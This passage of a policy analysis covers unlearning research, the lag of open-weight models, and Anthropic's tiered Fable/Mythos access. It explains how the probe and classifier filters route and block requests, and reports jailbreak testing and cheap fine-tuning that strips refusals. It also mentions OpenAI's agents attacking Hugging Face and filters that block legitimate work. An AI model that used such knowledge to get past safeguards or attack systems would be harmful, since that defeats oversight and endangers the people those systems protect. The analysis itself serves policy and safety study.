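*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why unlearned knowledge comes back so easily. The researchers trained one small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one on both English and Korean text, until the two gave almost identical outputs. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one relearned it much faster. Its weights evidently still held much of what it had learned about Korean, even though its outputs didn't show it.

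Lee and colleagues also trained a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the English-only model. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. This suggested that a developer could suppress an ability with ordinary unlearning and then distil the result into a new network, which would learn the old network's behaviour without most of its hidden knowledge. The method also worked for removing multiplication and division from a model while keeping addition and subtraction, though it worked less well when the unlearning step was done poorly.

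Training a new network is expensive, so they developed a cheaper version that only partly erases the old one:

new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × noise

Here α sets how far the weights move towards random values, and β sets the strength of the noise. If α is 0.6, β is 0.1 and the noise is 1, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.26. The developer then repairs the damaged network by training it to imitate the unlearned model. A larger α makes the lost ability harder to restore but requires more repair.

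At its strongest, this method produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and it used 60% to 80% as much compute as the retraining. For a model of gpt-oss's size, that would be about 3 to 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or roughly $3 million to $4 million at the same assumed price. The method saves more on labelling than on compute, because the developer has to label only 0.01% of the training data. Companies that already distil large models into smaller ones could add the unlearning step at little extra cost.

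The method also made unlearning last longer on the WMDP benchmark. But it aimed to match the results of training on filtered data, and fine-tuning could probably undo the Deep Ignorance filter for under $100. The main experiments also used models with about 100 million parameters and abilities that are easy to separate, such as writing Korean and writing English. A model could hardly lose the ability to plan an attack and still be able to plan a research project.

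In Casper and colleagues' review of August 2026, the best independently confirmed resistance was still several hundred fine-tuning steps. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026), published the following month, presents a method meant to stop a model from later acquiring a chosen ability, even from harmless data that its developer has never seen. That goal is much closer to what a ceiling on open weights needs. Given how earlier defences fared, a regulator should wait for outsiders to attack the method before relying on it.

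### How far open models lag behind

If open-weight models cannot be made to resist harmful fine-tuning, the risk depends largely on how capable they are. In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open and closed models on hacking tests. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Refusals had little effect on the tests, but the true gap may be slightly smaller because AISI made no special effort to bring out the open models' full ability.

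Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of findings, has the more recent figure of six to seven months.

| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall capability | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall capability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The lag may be larger on tests that developers cannot study in advance. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post that analyses 17 benchmarks, finds a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones.

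All of these estimates are short compared with the time it takes to pass a law, which is a serious problem for any ceiling set relative to the frontier. Suppose regulators let developers publish any model that scores at least 8 points below the best closed model on Epoch AI's index, the average gap in early 2026. GPT-5.5 Pro scored about 159 in April 2026, so the limit would have been about 151. If the frontier then rose by 16.6 points in a year, as it has on average, the limit would rise to about 168. Developers could then legally publish models that score well above GPT-5.5 Pro, though a model with a given score would be just as dangerous as before.

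A fixed limit avoids this only if it covers the developers of open models in every country. If it let companies exceed the limit with closed models as long as they guarded them, open models might reach the same level about half a year later. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models' cyber risks does not cover open models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

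The lag gives defenders some time to prepare. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. A software company with early access to a stronger closed model might find and fix such flaws first. But the lag is an average over past releases, and AISI warns that it does not predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

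### What a limit on open weights would cost

Open models have benefits that hosted ones cannot fully provide. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone. Users can adapt a model to a specialised task, and nobody else can change or withdraw their copy once they depend on it. Open models can also be very cheap to run. AISI estimates that a long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

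Open weights also benefit researchers, including some who work on safety. Much of the evidence in this section exists because people could download models and experiment on them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls open access a meaningful contribution to research and innovation, but argues that developers who publish weights should invest in safeguards that survive modification. Casper and colleagues add that open weights keep power over AI from concentrating in a few companies.

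Some defenders of open models also argue that these models improve security. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted by The Next Web considers this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Both could be right about different victims, since Hugging Face has far more AI expertise than most hospitals.

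A ceiling well above today's open models would preserve nearly all these benefits for now. A ceiling at or below the level of those models would mainly stop new releases, because existing copies would stay in circulation. Developers could also release models in stages, for example by hosting a model for several months before publishing its weights, to find unexpected uses while they can still withdraw it. Casper and colleagues discuss keeping some of a model's layers on the developer's server, or encrypting the weights so that users need the developer's help to run the model. But attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and current encryption methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, over a thousand times smaller than gpt-oss-120b.

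## Restricted access to hosted models: Claude Mythos and Claude Fable

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can let some users do more with it than others. Anthropic does this by offering the same model as two product lines. Anyone can buy access to Claude Fable, but only organisations that Anthropic has approved can use Claude Mythos.

The arrangement began with Claude Mythos Preview, which made "a striking leap" on many benchmarks, according to Anthropic's *System Card* of 7 April 2026. The model could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help, so Anthropic released it only to Project Glasswing, a small group of security teams and makers of critical software. The release notes, *Project Glasswing*, add that filters monitored these partners for misuse but did not block them.

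On 9 June Anthropic gave those partners Mythos 5 and released Fable 5 to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards good enough for a public release. Anthropic had since improved the filters around the model without making the model weaker. It expected users to find Mythos 5 comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, and its *System Card* (2026) for the new pair confirms that Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5.

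The current versions, released on 9 November, work the same way. The table draws on Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and its product page *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Same model | Same model |
| Who can use it | Paying subscribers and developers | Organisations that pass a check for cybersecurity or life sciences work |
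| Requests flagged as hacking | Usually go to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model | Fewer blocks for organisations in the cybersecurity programme |
| Requests flagged as risky biology | Usually go to Claude Opus 5 | Fewer blocks for organisations in the life sciences programme |

Anthropic can also set permissions by subject. In June it planned to give some biologists a version without the biology filters but with the hacking filters. Two more filters cover frontier AI development, such as designing AI chips or building software for large training runs, and attempts to distil Fable into a competing model.

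### How the filters work

Fable's hacking filter has two stages. A probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. If the probe flags a conversation, a separate language model examines it, and the two results together determine whether it is blocked.

Suppose the probe flags 99% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. The second model then blocks 98% of the harmful requests it sees and 5% of the harmless ones. Together they block

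0.99 × 0.98 ≈ 97% of harmful requests, and

0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of harmless requests.

These rates are invented, but they show why even accurate filters annoy legitimate users. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, the filters stop 97 of them and block about 5,000 harmless ones, so about 98% of the blocked requests are harmless.

When a request is blocked in Anthropic's own apps, an Opus model answers it instead and the user sees a notice. Developers who use Fable through its API get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback.

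Anthropic also keeps a record of all traffic on these models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. It logs every time an employee looks at the data. For customers who do not want Anthropic to store their data, it is preparing a system that runs the safety checks on the customer's own infrastructure. Until that is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 without any data retention, which leaves a temporary gap in the record.

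### How much hacking ability the public gets

Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, which covers 41 flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable version of the engine and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build a working attack. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 completed an average of 10.75 of the test's 16 steps, compared with 9.90 for Mythos Preview and 5.56 for Opus 4.8.

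Fable's filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts at these tasks, but only after 27 turns on average, so the stronger model had usually done some of the work before the filters triggered. Even so, Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that when Anthropic attacked Fable 5.1's safeguards, every successful attack ran on the fallback model.

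The ceiling on hacking help for the public is therefore roughly what Opus 4.8 can do. Two inspectors could check this by running the same tests on both models, without deciding how much hacking ability is too much. The ceiling moves if Anthropic changes the fallback. In November, Anthropic still used Opus 4.8 as the fallback for hacking but had moved the biology fallback up to Opus 5.

A tougher test would include jailbreaks, which are requests disguised or phrased to get past safeguards. Before the June launch, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that would work on nearly any request, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic called its safeguards extremely difficult to break, "though not impossible".

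### Trying to train the ability out

Filters would matter less if the public model were bad at hacking. A week after announcing Project Glasswing, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's hacking ability during training, meaning to reduce it more than other abilities. Anthropic did not report in the announcement how well this worked. It described Opus 4.7 as less advanced at hacking than Mythos Preview, but Opus 4.7 was less capable overall, so it would probably have been worse at hacking anyway. Measuring the effect would require comparing Opus 4.7 with a version trained without the intervention, like the unfiltered model in the Deep Ignorance experiment.

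In July Anthropic kept cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic later found that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all its hacking tests. This comparison has the same weakness, because Anthropic judged Opus 5 no more capable overall than Fable 5 in the Opus 5 *System Card* (2026), and Mythos 5.1 is a newer version of Fable 5.

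The next Opus model caught up. Anthropic's product page gives these scores:

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5, safeguards off | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench (hacking) | 61.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% |
| CVE Rediscovery (hacking) | 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% |
| Designing proteins that bind to a target | 79.1% | 82.6% | 85.1% |

Without its filters, Opus 5.5 is better at hacking than Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous to offer the public unfiltered. Whether or not Anthropic also left hacking tasks out of Opus 5.5's training, it did not keep the model's hacking ability below the level at which it restricts access. This fits the earlier evidence that a model can learn much of the skill from ordinary programming. Anthropic therefore has to filter its Opus models too, and security teams can apply for fuller access to Opus 5.5 through the same programme as for Mythos.

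OpenAI's own cybersecurity model, GPT-6 Cyber, scores 61% on CyScenarioBench in the same comparison. But the tasks differed between companies, so the score does not show whether OpenAI's model is weaker.

### Nineteen days offline

Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their release. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* dates the suspension to 12 June and attributes it to a US export-control directive. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, traces the controls to a jailbreak technique. Both models returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

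A persistent attacker could get past a filter that fails 1% of the time, but Anthropic can see the blocked attempts on its servers and may close the account first. That makes a small failure rate less serious for a hosted model than for an open-weight one, where an attacker can keep trying in private. An attacker with many accounts would be harder to spot.

The suspension is the clearest demonstration that access to a hosted model can be withdrawn after release. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss in the same way after publishing its weights. The suspension was also blunt, because it removed the vetted defenders' access to Mythos as well as withdrawing Fable.

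Anthropic can make smaller changes just as quickly. At launch, the filter for frontier AI development could weaken Fable's help without any notice to the user. After complaints, Anthropic replaced this with a visible switch to an Opus model. It had updated the system card by 11 June, two days after launch.

### Legitimate work that the filters block

At launch, Anthropic made the filters too broad so that it could release Fable sooner. They sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, including ordinary scientific questions. One exercise gave Anthropic some reason for caution. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with an AI specialist and Mythos 5 on a plan to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the biologists were general microbiologists, and two of their teams beat all three teams that had plant-disease specialists. Six teams are too few to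 prove much, but the result suggests that the model could make up for missing expertise, which someone designing a weapon might also lack.

Several figures give an idea of how much work the filters interrupted:

- In June the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions on average.
- In August Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85%, as Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports. It continued to block dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology.
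- In September Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. paddo attributes the gap to hacking filters that triggered on tasks unrelated to hacking.
- In November Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as before.

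None of these figures is an error rate. The 5% includes any sessions that Anthropic was right to interrupt, and the two reductions do not show how many of the remaining blocks are mistakes. The Terminal-Bench gap is the most informative figure, because nobody was attempting anything harmful and the two models have the same weights. A regulator could ask for the same comparison on a wide range of ordinary work. It could also ask for the share of attacks that still get through, because a company could reduce its false alarms by blocking less.

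The filters also affect some users more than others. A novelist may never trigger one, while a virologist may lose access to the stronger model for much of the working day. The verification programmes are meant to help users like the virologist, but only if their organisation applies and Anthropic accepts it.

### The company's own use

Anthropic's filters limit the service it sells but leave the ability in the model's weights, and the company decides who may use that ability. Anthropic's own staff used Mythos 5 extensively before its release.

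This matters most for AI research. Fable's filter on frontier AI development is meant to avoid speeding up other companies that might have weaker safeguards. However, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that AI is already making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times. At 1.9 times, a year's progress takes a little over six months. If a ceiling is meant to prevent recursive self-improvement, a filter on customers restricts the wrong people, since the leading companies have the chips, the staff and the strongest models.

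Accidents can also start inside a company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, so a limit on customers would not have stopped them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the kinds of misalignment it considers most plausible are more likely to cause catastrophic harm through the company's own use than through customers' use. Anthropic monitors internal use and confines some of it to sandboxes, but it sets these limits itself and can relax them as quickly as it relaxed the biology filter. A legal ceiling would have to cover internal use from the first day a model runs and give outside inspectors access to the logs.

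### Theft of the weights

A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the filters, because they are separate programs. The model's trained refusals would remain, but fine-tuning removes those cheaply, as the experiments on open-weight models showed.

Anthropic thinks that a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of getting Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It does not believe such states are making this a priority, and says it is still developing its protections.

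The danger begins as soon as the weights exist, even if the company never releases the model. A government that relied on restricted access would therefore need to set security standards before training begins and forbid companies from training models they could not protect from likely thieves.
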